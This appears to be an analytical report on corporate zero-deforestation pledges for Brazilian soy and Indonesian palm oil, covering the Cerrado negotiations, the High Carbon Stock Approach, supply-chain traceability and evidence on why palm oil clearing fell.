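That 83% includes refiners that had a policy but weren't carrying it out. Ten Kate and colleagues counted a policy as carried out if the refiner disclosed its suppliers and had a working complaints system. By that test, coverage fell to 78%. Eight of the 25 largest refiners either failed the test or had no policy.

The Indonesian government gave some refiners without NDPE policies a safe market. It requires fuel companies to blend palm oil into diesel, and it set no environmental conditions when it chose the suppliers. For 2020 it allocated 19% of this business to three refiners without such policies. Their allocation was only about 3% of the country's expected palm oil output, but one of the three, Darmex Agro, planned to use almost all of its refining capacity for it, so pressure from brands such as Nestlé or Unilever was little threat to the company.

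Foreign buyers can provide a similar outlet. South Korea subsidises biofuel without environmental conditions. *Behind Korea's Biofuels*, a report by the climate campaign group Solutions for Our Climate, found that none of the Korean palm oil importers it identified had a no-deforestation policy. The group warns that suppliers who can't meet European rules may sell to Korea instead.

Traders' pledges can reach customers who never asked for them, as they did in India. In 2019, refiners without NDPE policies used 71% of the crude palm oil that India imported. But exporters with policies had supplied at least 49% of the imports. That left 2.8 to 5.5 million of the 10.8 million tonnes without a policy from either the exporter or the refiner.

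That protection disappears if an exporter runs two supply chains, a clean one for strict customers and another for everyone else. Villoria and colleagues assumed that soy traders would find this too expensive. In their model, if every company that sold to the EU had applied a no-deforestation rule to all its Brazilian soy, the rule would have saved 419,000 hectares of forest in Brazil between 2011 and 2016, after accounting for leakage. The same rule for companies that sold to China would have saved 429,000. The EU had less than a fifth of the trade and China more than two-thirds, but the results are close because most exporters sold to both.

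This argument depends mostly on the assumption about cost. Traders had already kept non-GM soy separate for European customers, at Santarém for example, so they could separate supplies when the business was worth enough. Villoria and colleagues themselves warn that traders might split their supply or leave the European market.

### The shift to China

When the moratorium began, Europe bought 64% of Brazil's soymeal exports but only 38% of its soybean exports, according to Brandão and colleagues. China already bought 45% of the soybeans, so Europe was not the only important customer. Europe's leverage came from its soymeal purchases and from the traders' crushing plants in Europe.

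China's share of Brazil's soy exports rose from 68% in 2011 to 82% in 2017, while the EU's fell from 18% to 9%. In 2025 China bought about 79% of Brazil's exported soybeans. Traders now have much less business to lose if a European retailer stops buying from them.

Chinese demand for soy doesn't have to drive deforestation. According to Mongabay's *Cargill rejects Cerrado soy moratorium, pledges $30 million search for ideas* (2019), COFCO, a Chinese state-owned trader, supported extending the Amazon pact's approach to the Cerrado. But China's government has not required deforestation-free soy, and Chinese shoppers have not run a campaign like the one against McDonald's.

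### The same traders say no in the Cerrado

In 2017 environmental groups published the Cerrado Manifesto, which called for an end to clearing native vegetation for soy and cattle. It did not quite demand a moratorium, but it offered the Amazon pact as a model. By 2019 more than 70 companies supported the manifesto, including McDonald's, Tesco, Unilever and Walmart.

The Cerrado needed a moratorium more than the Amazon did. Between 2000 and 2021 soy replaced about 3.5 million hectares of native vegetation there, 3.2 times as much as in the Amazon. Largely the same traders bought soy from both regions, and they already had the tools to monitor farms. A new Cerrado Working Group brought them together with campaigners and officials. The campaigners wanted a cut-off date in 2020, but the traders refused to extend the moratorium, and the talks ended without an agreement.

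One difference was that traders had more supply at stake in the Cerrado, where farmers grew soy on 11.7 million hectares in 2006, compared with 1.4 million in the Amazon. The two biomes had similar amounts of land left for expansion, but the Cerrado already had silos, roads and established growers, and companies expected future harvests to pay for those investments. But modelling described in Nature-based Solutions Initiative's *Science vs politics* (2026) found that Brazil could extend the pact to the Cerrado and still grow enough soy to meet demand until 2050. The main losers from an extension would have been owners of uncleared land.

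Those owners could also clear land legally, since the Forest Code requires farms across much of the Cerrado to keep only 20–35% of their native vegetation. Lisa Rausch told Mongabay that owners could legally clear more than 38 million hectares, of which up to 15 million would suit soy. In June 2019 Cargill published a letter to Brazilian farmers opposing a Cerrado moratorium, and the company told Mongabay that it would not support one that "simply cuts off farmers for exercising their legal land rights". It offered $30 million for other ideas.

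Glenn Hurowitz, who had negotiated with Wilmar, said Cargill was afraid that other traders would buy whatever it refused. A joint pledge is supposed to remove that fear, and two large rivals, COFCO and to a lesser degree Louis Dreyfus, were open to stronger action. But the fear had some basis, since the six largest traders handled just over half of exports, according to Africa Live. Even if all six had agreed, farmers would have had far more other buyers than in the Amazon.

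The farmers were also better organised. Nobody had asked them to join the Amazon talks, but the traders insisted on including them in the Cerrado talks, which brought the strongest opponents of a deal into the negotiations. The farmers' associations left after Jair Bolsonaro won the presidency in 2018. Aprosoja then threatened to take the traders' association to the competition authority over the existing Amazon pact. An interviewee quoted by Brandão and colleagues called this "a demonstration of power to curb the Cerrado agreement".

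### Paying farmers not to clear

The working group had tried to win farmers over with a plan to pay those licensed to clear land for leaving it uncleared. Traders would refuse soy from anyone who still cleared land after the cut-off date.

When traders refuse a farmer's soy, the farmer bears most of the cost. Garrett and colleagues conclude that paying farmers to keep their forest will always cost the companies more, because they have to offer more than the farmers would earn from soy. According to Africa Live, they estimated that the money supporters of such payments hoped to raise would protect at most about 200,000 hectares from five years of pressure from soy. At the average rate since 2000, soy would replace about 800,000 hectares in that time.

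The companies said the fund fell short of the amount required, but the campaign groups said nobody had set a minimum. Farmers also disliked the plan, partly because it took too little account of differences in land values across the Cerrado.

The traders later started a smaller programme of their own. WBCSD, a business association that runs the traders' sustainability forum, put the cost at $50 million in *Six leading agribusinesses launch a financial model for deforestation-free soy*. Its *Soft Commodities Forum 2025 Annual Report* said companies had invested $10 million and attracted another $2.4 million, which helped 720 farms and protected 400,000 hectares. That is about $31 a hectare over several years, which is unlikely to dissuade a farmer who seriously meant to plant soy. Much of the 400,000 hectares was probably not in immediate danger.

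### Which difference mattered most?

European importers threatened in letters to stop buying Brazilian soy unless the traders protected the Cerrado. The traders did not, and the importers kept buying. Several industry interviewees told Brandão and colleagues that clearing in the Cerrado had never put their reputations at risk. Few European shoppers had heard of the region, and Greenpeace, which had led the Amazon campaign, had stepped back from the talks.

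The traders had also become harder to embarrass by 2017. In 2006 they had no data to answer Greenpeace with, but now they had their own maps and could argue that 90% of the clearing was unrelated to soy. That figure is doubtful, because the industry's method doesn't count land that farmers use as pasture before planting soy.

The traders had opposed a moratorium since the talks began, before the 2018 election. The lack of a credible threat from customers therefore explains their first refusal better than the industry interviewees' account, which conveniently puts much of the blame on Bolsonaro and the farmers. The farmers' political strength then made it risky for the traders to change their minds.

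### When pressure on traders works

The three supply chains and the Cerrado failure suggest five conditions. The table gives the evidence that would count against each.

| Condition | What would show it to be wrong |
|---|---|
| Outside buyers can't take the refused crop at close to the full price | Clearing falls as much where the signatories buy a third of the crop as where they buy nine-tenths |
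| Customers the traders can't easily replace are ready to leave | Traders accept a costly pledge without such a threat, or hold out after those customers have left |
| The traders give up little of their supply | Traders adopt and keep a pledge that rules out much of the growth they were counting on |
| Farmers and governments can't make the pledge expensive | A pact survives a penalty like Mato Grosso's tax law, and customers don't cover the cost |
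| Running two supply chains costs more than applying one rule | Traders separate their supplies cheaply, and clearing still falls across the region |

The palm oil case counts against the third condition. Golden Agri-Resources had large expansion plans in forested provinces, yet it accepted limits on clearing after losing five well-known customers. A strong enough threat may therefore make up for a high cost. The Cerrado case can't show whether this is true, because the cost there was high and the threat was weak. A better test would be a case in which important customers stopped buying from traders who had a lot to lose by giving in.

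## What do palm oil pledges forbid, and can compliance be traced?

A palm oil trader with an NDPE policy, the kind Wilmar published in 2013, promises that neither it nor its suppliers will clear forest, plant on peat, or exploit workers and local people. The peat rule is fairly easy to apply, because a surveyor can drill into the ground to check for peat. The forest rule was much harder to apply, because loggers had already been through much of Indonesia's lowland forest, and villagers had farmed parts of it and let the trees grow back. A single concession, the area a government licenses to a plantation company, could contain tall forest, bare ground and every stage of regrowth in between.

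When campaigners worried about the forest, the industry usually answered that new plantations would go only on "degraded" land. But *A short history of the High Carbon Stock concept* (Poynton, 2014) points out that most countries' laws don't clearly define the term. People used it for logged forest as well as grassland.

### A number on a flip chart

Golden Agri-Resources (GAR), Greenpeace and Poynton's non-profit, The Forest Trust, met in a Jakarta hotel on 8 November 2010 to try to agree on a definition of "forest". They wanted a test that was cheap, worked in any country, and made ecological and commercial sense, according to *Missing the forest for the data?* (Cheyns, Silva-Castañeda and Aubert, 2020). The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's definition did not suit them. Poynton thought it would have classified most parks in Jakarta as forest.

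Poynton wrote "35" on a flip chart, meaning 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare in above-ground vegetation. An Indonesian government climate unit and a Roundtable working group were already considering a threshold at or near that figure. The rationale was that a mature oil palm plantation stores about 35 tonnes per hectare, so replacing vegetation that holds less should not add carbon to the atmosphere, as long as the soil isn't peat.

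When Greenpeace and Golden Agri-Resources (GAR) met, nobody in the room knew what a forest with 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare looked like. Greenpeace asked what GAR would do if fieldwork put 70% of a concession off limits. GAR replied a day later that it would respect the threshold if the rest of the industry did too and Indonesian law allowed it. Three years later, Wilmar's chief executive asked for the same protection from competitors.

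Survey teams then measured trees in GAR's concessions and found six vegetation types, according to Earthworm Foundation's *High Carbon Stock Forest Study Report Published* (2012). Scrub held an average of 27 tonnes of carbon per hectare, and regrowing forest held 60. Poynton found it reassuring that the midpoint between the two was around 35–40, but it is actually 43.5. The error matters little, because he and his colleagues had come to treat the number as a rough guide to the forest's condition. UN Environment also describes the method as having no absolute carbon threshold, and assessors instead use the structure and density of the vegetation.

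### Sorting the land

The method became known as the High Carbon Stock Approach. Before an assessment starts, the company must have a legal right to the land, stop clearing it, and get local people's agreement to the study. Under the HCV Resource Network's *HCV-HCSA Assessment Manual* (2017), a licensed assessor leads the work, and the licensing scheme checks the report. The company still commissions the assessment, so the assessor has some reason to please it.

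Software first sorts a satellite image into types of vegetation. Field teams then measure trees in sample plots and correct the map. The descriptions in the table come mainly from Tools for Transformation's training slides, *GIS Metodologi Day 2 Session 1 Stratifikasi* (2017).

| Type of vegetation | What grows there | Counts as forest? |
|---|---|---|
| High, medium and low density forest | Natural forest, from dense to heavily thinned | Yes |
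| Young regenerating forest | Mostly young regrowth, with some older forest left | Yes |
| Scrub | Grass and a few woody plants on recently cleared land | No |
| Open land | Grass or food crops on newly cleared land | No |

The distinction between scrub and young regenerating forest is crucial because a company may plant oil palm on scrub but not on protected forest. Scrub can become protected forest after a few more years of growth, so it is important that companies are required to stop clearing before the assessment.

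Not all of the forest on the map ends up protected. Small patches deteriorate faster than large ones, and forest near an edge suffers more from what happens outside. The analyst therefore joins patches that touch, then measures each one's core, the part more than 100 metres from the edge. A strip of forest 200 metres wide and five kilometres long covers 100 hectares but has no core.

The next steps follow a decision tree in version 2.0 of the method's toolkit, which Xu (2019), in *High Carbon Stock Approach and Analysis to Southeast Asia Regions*, reproduces:

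- If the core is larger than 100 hectares, the company should protect the patch.
- It should also protect any smaller patch within 200 metres of one of these large patches, because animals can move between them.
- If an isolated patch has a core of 10 to 100 hectares, the analyst checks how close it is to roads, villages and other threats. The company should protect it if the risk is low, or if it contains more than 10 hectares of the denser kinds of forest. Otherwise its fate depends on its value for wildlife.
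- If an isolated patch has a core under 10 hectares, the company can usually plant it or trade it for land elsewhere. In landscapes with less than 30% forest, where small patches matter more, someone must check its wildlife first.

### One concession, start to finish

Suppose a company has a 2,000-hectare concession in West Kalimantan. The concession has no peat, and forest covers about half of the surrounding landscape. The map shows four patches of forest, 702 hectares in all. The other 1,298 hectares are scrub and open land, including 250 hectares of village farms and gardens.

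Patch A covers 600 hectares and has a large core, so it stays. Patch B covers only 50 hectares but lies 150 metres from A, so it stays too.

Patch C is a square of 36 hectares beside a road, well away from the others. Each side is 600 metres long, so the core is 400 metres by 400 metres, or 16 hectares. The road puts the patch at risk, and all of it is young regrowth. A wildlife survey finds nothing important there. Patch D is an isolated square of 16 hectares with a core of only four hectares. The company may be able to plant both patches.

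If the company takes patches C and D, it has to give up more land than it takes. The toolkit's term for this is "give and take". The two patches total 52 hectares, so the company offers to let 60 hectares of scrub beside A and B grow back into forest.

The villagers have meanwhile drawn their own map, which marks 120 hectares of patch A as old rice fields that they plan to farm again. The village keeps these fields, along with the farms and gardens.

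| Land | Hectares | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Patch A, without the old rice fields | 480 | Protected forest |
| Patch B | 50 | Protected forest |
| Scrub beside A and B | 60 | Regrows as forest |
| Village farms, gardens and old rice fields | 370 | Village |
| Patches C and D | 52 | Oil palm |
| Other scrub and open land | 988 | Oil palm |

The company can plant 1,040 hectares, just over half of its concession, if the villagers consent to the final plan. Before the exchange it could have planted slightly more, but it would have had to work around two awkward patches of forest. Plantation managers care about such fragmentation. In 2013 a manager at Golden Veroleum Liberia (GVL), whose main investor is GAR, complained to Cheyns and colleagues that the method left "a very fragmented operating environment".

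### Land that satellites can't see

GAR first tried the method in West Kalimantan and Liberia without asking how local people used the land. Dayak farmers in Kalimantan clear a field, grow rice, leave the field to regrow for years, and then come back. At any time, far more of their land is resting than under crops. An assessor who doesn't know this will classify a recently rested field as scrub, which the company may plant, and an older one as forest, which nobody may clear, so the family could lose its land either way.

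Field visits don't necessarily correct the mistake. One villager said that fields his community had left for six to ten years may now look like forest. Another, in Indonesia, objected to the labels on the company's map, saying, "There is no HCS here." In his view, the trees were regrowth on his ancestors' land, which future generations would need.

Forest Peoples Programme, a group that supports the rights of people who live in forests, publicised these complaints in 2014 and 2015, and the method changed. The first version of *The HCS Approach Toolkit* (2015) had a chapter on community rights. Under version 2.0, community land cannot be planted or set aside for conservation without the community's consent. Local people can refuse at several points, from the first field visits to the final plan, under a principle called free, prior and informed consent.

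Cheyns and colleagues think the changes didn't go far enough. To negotiate, villagers have to state their needs in hectares and estimate what their children will require decades from now. But Dayak farmers measure a field by its harvest and by the seed it takes to sow it. The method also treats much of what people value about a place as replaceable. For example, a Greenpeace representative suggested that farmed buffalo could replace the wild meat villagers hunted in the forest.

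A poor village also has little bargaining power against a plantation company. Its residents may give up land because they see no other way out of poverty, even if nobody forces them. Cheyns and colleagues cite a 2015 report in which the campaign group Global Witness condemned the way GVL had expanded in south-eastern Liberia.

Cheyns and colleagues took the villagers' words from Forest Peoples Programme's reports. Their own 13 interviews were with staff of Greenpeace, The Forest Trust, GAR, GVL and Forest Peoples Programme. Still, misclassifying the rice fields is a serious flaw under any theory of how people value land. The organisation behind the method has since issued an advice note on such fields, and the note is listed in High Carbon Stock Approach's *The HCSA Toolkit*.

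### The industry's rival definition

In January 2014 five large palm oil companies signed the Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto. They promised to pay for a scientific study to set their own threshold, according to The Star's *Protecting high carbon stock forests* (2015). Eco-Business' *Row erupts over magic number that could save forests from palm oil* reports that Wilmar agreed to pay for part of the study and Unilever joined its steering committee.

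The resulting method, HCS+, was meant to make palm oil carbon-neutral. Its draft report allowed clearing land with up to 25 to 75 tonnes of above-ground carbon per hectare. The draft also left "forest" undefined, according to Mongabay's *Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto group's high carbon stock forests study would continue* (2015).

The difference between 35 and 75 tonnes mattered because GAR's survey had found an average of 60 tonnes in regenerating forest. Considering carbon alone, the upper limit would have let a company clear all of the young regrowth in the example above. To stay carbon neutral, a company that cleared forest storing 75 tonnes per hectare and planted palms storing 35 would have had to store another 40 tonnes for every hectare cleared, for instance by letting forest grow back somewhere else.

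The study's leader, John Raison, argued that HCS+ covered much more than carbon. In his *Presentation to the RSPO Round Table* (2015) he said it would do more to protect human rights and be economically viable for companies and acceptable to governments. Jonathon Porritt, who co-chaired the steering committee, said the study let the industry reconcile "its wholly legitimate economic interests" with protecting forests, according to Eco-Business' *When is tree-cutting deforestation?*

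But a carbon-neutral plantation can still replace a forest, so a customer that had promised "no deforestation" could not honestly rely on a method that allowed this. Carbon is also a poor proxy for everything else a forest provides. *Change in Carbon Stocks Arising from Land use Conversion to Oil Palm*, a 2014 scientific review from a network led by the University of York, concluded that companies should also consider wildlife, food supply and local people before converting land. Any method that relies on carbon alone has this problem, and HCS+ relied on its carbon figure more heavily than the older method did.

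Poynton accused the manifesto companies of continuing to clear potential forest while their study ran. He was not neutral, since he had helped invent the competing method. But having two definitions was convenient for growers, who could choose the looser one and still claim to protect "high carbon stock" forest.

The two camps reached a Convergence Agreement in November 2016, and version 2.0 of the toolkit followed in 2017. *Toolkit Version 2.0 Launched* describes the new toolkit as a means of protecting "regenerating and secondary forests", so the original group had won the main argument. The agreement also produced stronger social requirements and a plan to adapt the method for small farmers. In November 2018, eight years after the meeting in Jakarta, the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil made the method part of its certification standard.

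### Small farms and forested countries

The standard assessment suits large companies in landscapes with fragmented forest. The 2017 manual did not cover smallholders or landscapes with more than 80% forest.

A family with a few hectares can't hire a licensed assessor, a mapping expert and a specialist in community work. The rules on forest patches don't suit small farms either. A two-hectare square of forest is about 140 metres across, so it has no core. It would probably be classed as land that can be planted, even if forty neighbours each had a similar patch and together the patches were worth saving.

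The High Carbon Stock Approach therefore developed a simplified toolkit for Indonesian smallholders. In May 2026 it handed the toolkit to an Indonesian non-profit that helps small farmers map and protect their forests (*HCSA and Farmers for Forest Protection Foundation Announce Future Stewardship*, 2026).

Heavily forested countries have a different objection. In Gabon, where forest covers most of the land, a ban on clearing any regenerating forest leaves few places for new plantations. People there could fairly complain that countries that cleared their forests earlier now have more freedom to farm.

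Olam, a Singapore agribusiness company, tested HCS+ on its estates in Gabon. By its own account (Olam 2016), it developed land only where carbon stocks were well below those of mature Central African forest and outside assessors had found no high conservation values. The comparison matters, because forest with much less carbon than that may still hold far more than scrub in Kalimantan. Poynton acknowledged that the right carbon figure might differ from country to country, but a looser limit for the most forested countries would apply where there is most forest to lose.

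### From the refinery back to the farm

A company can check its own concession against a forest map, but a refinery that buys oil from other companies first has to find out where the fruit grew.

Suppose a ship leaves Sumatra with 1,000 tonnes of palm oil, refined from crude oil that 20 mills delivered. The refinery knows which mills they were because it paid them. Most purchases come from mills with contracts of three to nine months, according to zu Ermgassen and colleagues, but refineries also buy single loads when supplies run short or the price is good. They often don't see the list of suppliers for these loads until after they have bought the oil.

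One of the 20 mills crushes 200,000 tonnes of fruit a year. Its owner's plantation supplies 120,000 tonnes and smallholders under contract supply 30,000. The mill has maps of all this land. It buys the remaining 50,000 tonnes from dealers, who collect fruit from hundreds of small farms and sometimes from one another. The mill can therefore trace 75% of its fruit to a plantation, but for the rest it knows the dealer's name and can only guess the district.

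Oil from different farms mixes in the mill's tank and again at the refinery. If one farmer grows palms inside a wildlife reserve and sells the fruit to a dealer, traces of his oil could be anywhere in the shipment, and nobody can test the oil to find out.

Mixing also makes tracing more expensive. To be sure that 1,000 tonnes of oil from a shared tank complies with a pledge, the refinery has to map every farm that might have supplied it, including many whose fruit went to other customers.

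This gap is large in practice. Smallholders grow 34% of Indonesia's oil palm fruit, and most of the independent ones sell through dealers. The large traders that zu Ermgassen and colleagues studied bought between 15% and 90% of their palm oil through intermediaries. Wilmar relied on intermediaries more than Sinar Mas because it had invested heavily in refineries, while Sinar Mas concentrated on growing and milling its own fruit. Only 4–7% of each trader's supply came through farmers' cooperatives, whose members are at least in a known area.

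Musim Mas, one of the four companies that handled 64% of Indonesia's palm oil exports in 2018, reported that it could trace 66% of its fruit to the plantation in 2020, up from 49% a year earlier. The figure measures only how much of the fruit has a known origin. Fruit from a plantation that recently cleared forest still counts towards the 66% if the company knows where the plantation is.

The missing third may also be the riskiest part, as indirect suppliers are in the Brazilian cattle trade. The study by zu Ermgassen and colleagues makes no similar comparison for palm oil, but a farmer with fruit from illegally cleared land has an obvious reason to sell it to a dealer who doesn't check where it was grown.

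Wilmar's 96.7% for 2023 includes suppliers' promises and plans, so it isn't comparable. Neither percentage would show compliance with the EU's new law, which requires the location of each plot.

### Who owns the plantation?

A policy that covers whole corporate groups, like Wilmar's, works only if the trader knows which companies belong to each group, so even a perfect map of farms would not always be enough to identify which companies to penalize.

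Suppose a businessman openly owns a plantation that sells to Wilmar. A second company, registered in his brother-in-law's name, clears 3,000 hectares of forest in Papua. The businessman pays for the work and his managers run it, but his name doesn't appear in the company's records. When Wilmar asks him to confirm that all his companies follow its policy, he can leave this one out. An owner can also hide behind a former employee, or behind a holding company in a country that keeps shareholders secret.

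Investigators look for other links, such as shared offices, directors, loans and bulldozers. These can be strong evidence that two companies have the same owner, but they rarely prove it, and the businessman can still deny that he owns his brother-in-law's company. The trader then has to decide whether to drop a large supplier on circumstantial evidence, knowing that a competitor may be less strict.

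The slow growth of oil palm also helps the hidden owner. Palms take two to five years to bear fruit. Until then, a new plantation has nothing to sell, so traders can't find it by tracing fruit. By the first harvest, the clearing is years old and the company may have been sold.

### Alerts, complaints and suspensions

Traders therefore monitor deforestation as well as tracing the fruit. Satellite services flag places where tree cover has recently disappeared, and a trader can compare these alerts with maps of its suppliers' land. Alerts need checking, because felling old palms for replanting can look like deforestation from space, and a neighbour may have done the clearing. The trader checks older images and the forest map, then asks the supplier for an explanation.

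If the case looks serious, the trader adds it to its grievance list, a public record of complaints against suppliers and the status of each. Campaign groups, journalists and villagers can file complaints too, and they often find things that satellites can't, such as a disputed land purchase or a hidden owner. The supplier usually has to stop clearing while the trader investigates.

A suspended supplier generally has to stop clearing, have its remaining forest assessed, and agree to restore or compensate for the damage before it can sell to the trader again. The trader has a reason to offer this route, because a supplier that can never return has little to gain by stopping. But growers may also learn that they can clear forest first and negotiate later.

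The trader also has a conflict of interest, because it decides which complaints are serious and when to close them, and it loses supply whenever it suspends a supplier. Publishing the list of complaints makes it harder to drop one quietly, but outsiders still have to read the list, compare it with what is happening in the forest, and object.

Like tracing, satellite monitoring depends on what suppliers declare. According to zu Ermgassen and colleagues, traders use it to look for forest loss on land their direct suppliers have declared. If a mill doesn't declare the farms that supply its dealers, or an owner hides a plantation, an alert there may never lead to a complaint.

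The High Carbon Stock Approach has had its own grievance unit and satellite monitoring platform, so people could take complaints to it as well as to the traders. But when it announced the transfer of the smallholder toolkit, it also said it was preparing to end its operations as a membership body. Traders and the Roundtable still rely on its definition of forest, so someone else may have to update that definition and settle disputes about what it means.

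## Why did palm oil deforestation in Indonesia fall?

Oil palm companies in Indonesia now clear about a sixth as much forest each year as they did around 2010. Lower palm oil prices explain a good part of the fall. The traders' pledges probably explain little of it, because clearing fell almost as much on plantations linked to companies without pledges as on those linked to companies with them.

### The size of the fall

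The longest yearly record comes from TheTreeMap, a group that maps plantations from satellite images and publishes the results on the Nusantara Atlas website. *Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion* (Gaveau, Locatelli and colleagues, 2022) describes the record for 2001 to 2019. Clearing is attributed to oil palm only if a plantation appeared in the same calendar year that the forest disappeared. The record includes old-growth forest, even where loggers had thinned it, but not young regrowth. The High Carbon Stock Approach protects some of that regrowth, so the record misses some of the clearing that NDPE policies forbid.

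The table adds Trase's averages, from Benedict and Heilmayr's *Indonesian palm oil exports and deforestation* (2024), and TheTreeMap's later counts. The counts come from Nusantara Atlas' *2023 Marks a Surge in Palm Oil Expansion in Indonesia*, *Industrial Palm Oil Deforestation in Indonesia Slows Slightly in 2024* and *Palm-Oil-Driven Deforestation Stable in Indonesia in 2025 but Doubles in Papua*.

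| Period | Forest converted per year (hectares) | Plantations counted | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 280,000 | Industrial and smallholder | Gaveau and colleagues |
| 2012 | 310,000 | Industrial and smallholder | Gaveau and colleagues |
| 2019 | 59,000 | Industrial and smallholder | Gaveau and colleagues |
| 2001–2016 average | 123,000 | Industrial | Gaveau and colleagues |
| 2008–2012 average | about 180,000 | Industrial | Benedict and Heilmayr |
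| 2017–2019 average | about 53,000 | Industrial | Gaveau and colleagues |
| 2018–2022 average | 32,406 | Industrial | Benedict and Heilmayr |
| 2022 | 22,000 | Industrial | Nusantara Atlas |
| 2023 | 34,353 | Industrial | Nusantara Atlas |
| 2024 | 30,956 | Industrial | Nusantara Atlas |
| 2025 | 31,073 | Industrial | Nusantara Atlas |

Average annual deforestation for palm oil in Indonesia fell by 82% between the two five-year periods that Trase compares. The lowest year was 2021. Clearing in 2025 was about 40% higher than in 2022, but most of that increase came in 2023 and the total has changed little since.

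Deforestation for oil palm in Indonesia peaked in 2012, but forest loss from all causes peaked in 2016, at 900,000 hectares. The 2016 figure includes damage from fires that burned large areas of Kalimantan, the Indonesian part of Borneo, in late 2015, because cloud hid much of that damage from satellites until the next year. The decline in total forest loss after 2016 therefore partly reflects the end of those fires.

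### Falling prices

The average price of crude palm oil rose from $261 a tonne in 2000 to $1,077 in 2011, as demand grew in China and India. By 2019 it had halved, to $523. Prices peaked in 2008 and 2011, and new planting peaked in 2009 and 2012, so growers seem to have responded to prices after about a year.

Gaveau and colleagues estimated that when the price fell by 1%, companies planted 1.08% less new industrial oil palm, and forest loss from all causes fell by 0.68%. Applied to the whole price fall between 2011 and 2019, the first figure gives:

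(523 ÷ 1,077)^1.08 ≈ 0.46

Lower palm oil prices should have reduced planting by about 54%. Planting by companies and smallholders together fell by 80%, from 800,000 hectares in 2012 to 160,000 in 2019. Prices could account for half to two-thirds of that fall, depending on how it is divided among causes.

The estimate is only a rough guide because it is a correlation over 19 years and may include the effects of other things that changed as prices fell, such as the pledges. But smallholders also planted less after 2012, at least on the plots that the maps could detect, and the pledges hardly reached them. *Limited reach of zero-deforestation commitments to Indonesian oil palm smallholders* (2026) found that few smallholders knew about the commitments, and that villages in pledged companies' sourcing areas had about as little deforestation as villages elsewhere.

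Auriga, an Indonesian environmental group whose plantation maps TheTreeMap used, also credits prices for the fall in deforestation, according to Eco-Business' *Indonesia is cutting down less forest for palm oil*.

### Plantations with and without a pledge

Stigler, Grabs and colleagues (2026) tested the pledges in *Zero-deforestation commitments in Indonesia’s palm oil sector achieve high compliance*. They linked plantation concessions to mills and the mills to their owners, then sorted the owners by whether they had promised to keep deforestation out of their whole supply. The table compares the share of forest that oil palm replaced each year before the pledges with the share in 2018–2020, when every pledged company in the data was carrying out its policy.

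| | Mill owner had a pledge | Mill owner had none |
|---|---|---|
| Concessions | 328 | 164 |
| Clearing per year, 2001–2012 | 7.10% | 7.12% |
| Clearing per year, 2018–2020 | 0.48% | 0.62% |
| Change (percentage points) | −6.63 | −6.50 |

Companies that made zero-deforestation commitments (ZDCs) mostly kept them. Only about 3% of their concessions were still losing more than 1% of their forest a year. But concessions without a commitment improved nearly as much, and the 0.12-point difference could easily be due to chance. "Deforestation has dropped dramatically across both companies with and without ZDCs," said Robert Heilmayr, who co-wrote the study, in UC Santa Barbara's *Declines in deforestation aren’t driven by corporate sustainability pledges*.

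Heilmayr had been more hopeful in 2022. Trase data then suggested that exporters with pledges had 30% less deforestation risk per tonne than their competitors, and he called this the "first clear evidence" of a link, according to SEI, a research institute that helps run Trase. Two years later, he and Benedict found that the advantage had gone. Exporters with pledges had 0.27 hectares of deforestation per 1,000 tonnes, and those without had 0.23. Both figures were far below the industry's 8.7 hectares in 2012.

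The 2026 study could have missed a real effect because it counts a concession as unpledged if the mill's owner had no pledge, even if the mill sold all its oil to Wilmar. Of the concessions that the researchers could link to a mill, 46% had a pledge when judged by the mill's owner and 86% when judged by the mill's main buyers. Stigler and colleagues repeated the test using buyers' pledges and again found no benefit, but this left only 27 unpledged concessions, and clearing in pledged and unpledged concessions had followed different trends even before the pledges.

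The pledges may also have influenced growers who weren't supplying a pledged company at the time. A link between a mill and a refiner had only a 47% chance of lasting from one year to the next. A grower who cleared forest while selling to an unpledged refiner might have found the next year that the only interested buyers had NDPE policies. If growers cleared less forest for this reason, the pledges also contributed to the fall in the unpledged group, and the comparison would miss that effect. Stigler and colleagues tried other comparison groups that were less exposed to this problem, and the results either agreed with the main finding or were unreliable.

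### Why Amazon soy was easier to study

The effect of palm oil pledges is harder to measure than that of the Soy Moratorium. Researchers studying the moratorium could compare land on either side of the Amazon biome's border before and after 2006. Palm oil pledges followed contracts and ownership instead, so pledged and unpledged plantations could be next to each other and even supply the same mill. Most companies adopted their pledges in 2013–14 and took until 2018 to put them fully into practice. Records of who bought from whom begin only in 2018, so some concessions that look unpledged may have supplied a pledged company during the years when clearing was falling fastest.

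Palm oil prices also began to fall after 2011, the year Indonesia stopped granting new concessions in much of its forest. New planting was already declining in 2013, before Wilmar published its policy that December.

### Government bans and certification

Indonesia's 2011 moratorium barred district governments from licensing new palm oil, timber or logging concessions in primary forest or on peat. It covered 69 million hectares. Norway had promised Indonesia up to $1 billion for reducing emissions from deforestation. Groom, Palmer and Sileci (2022), in *Carbon emissions reductions from Indonesia’s moratorium on forest concessions are cost-effective*, compared land under the moratorium with similar land outside it, using a triple-difference method like the one in the main soy study. They estimated that the moratorium had saved between 117,000 and 150,000 hectares of forest on dry land by 2018.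 They found no effect on peat forest and no sign that clearing had moved across the moratorium's boundaries.

That is at most about 21,000 hectares a year across three industries, while clearing for industrial oil palm alone fell by nearly 150,000 hectares a year between Trase's two periods. The moratorium also let companies keep clearing inside concessions they already held. Stigler and colleagues found that clearing there fell by more than 90%, so a ban on new concessions can't be the main reason for the decline.

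In late 2018 the government also froze new oil palm permits for three years. Most of the fall in deforestation had happened by then, so the freeze can at best have helped keep clearing low.

The peat rules are a more plausible cause because they applied to existing concessions. After the 2015 fires, Indonesia banned the clearing of deep peat in 2016 and tightened its rules on peat forest in 2017. Growers still converted 13,617 hectares of peat in 2021, according to Nusantara Atlas. This fell to 8,012 hectares in 2022, rose again, then fell to 7,593 in 2025. Neither the study of the moratorium nor that of the pledges isolates the effect of these rules.

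Certification by the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil reduced clearing on certified plantations. Kimberly Carlson, who led a 2018 study of its effect, also co-authored the 2026 paper that summarises the research. Most certified plantations had little forest left to save, and another study found that extra clearing outside Indonesia's official forest zone offset the savings. Certified oil is only about a fifth of world production, and the Roundtable adopted its strict rules against deforestation in late 2018, too late to explain the fall.

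### How much forest was left to clear?

By 2012 forest covered only 11% of the average pledged concession and 10% of the average unpledged one. Both groups had lost about half of the forest they had in 2000. Having so little forest left to clear could explain why companies found their pledges easy to keep and why companies without pledges did just as well.

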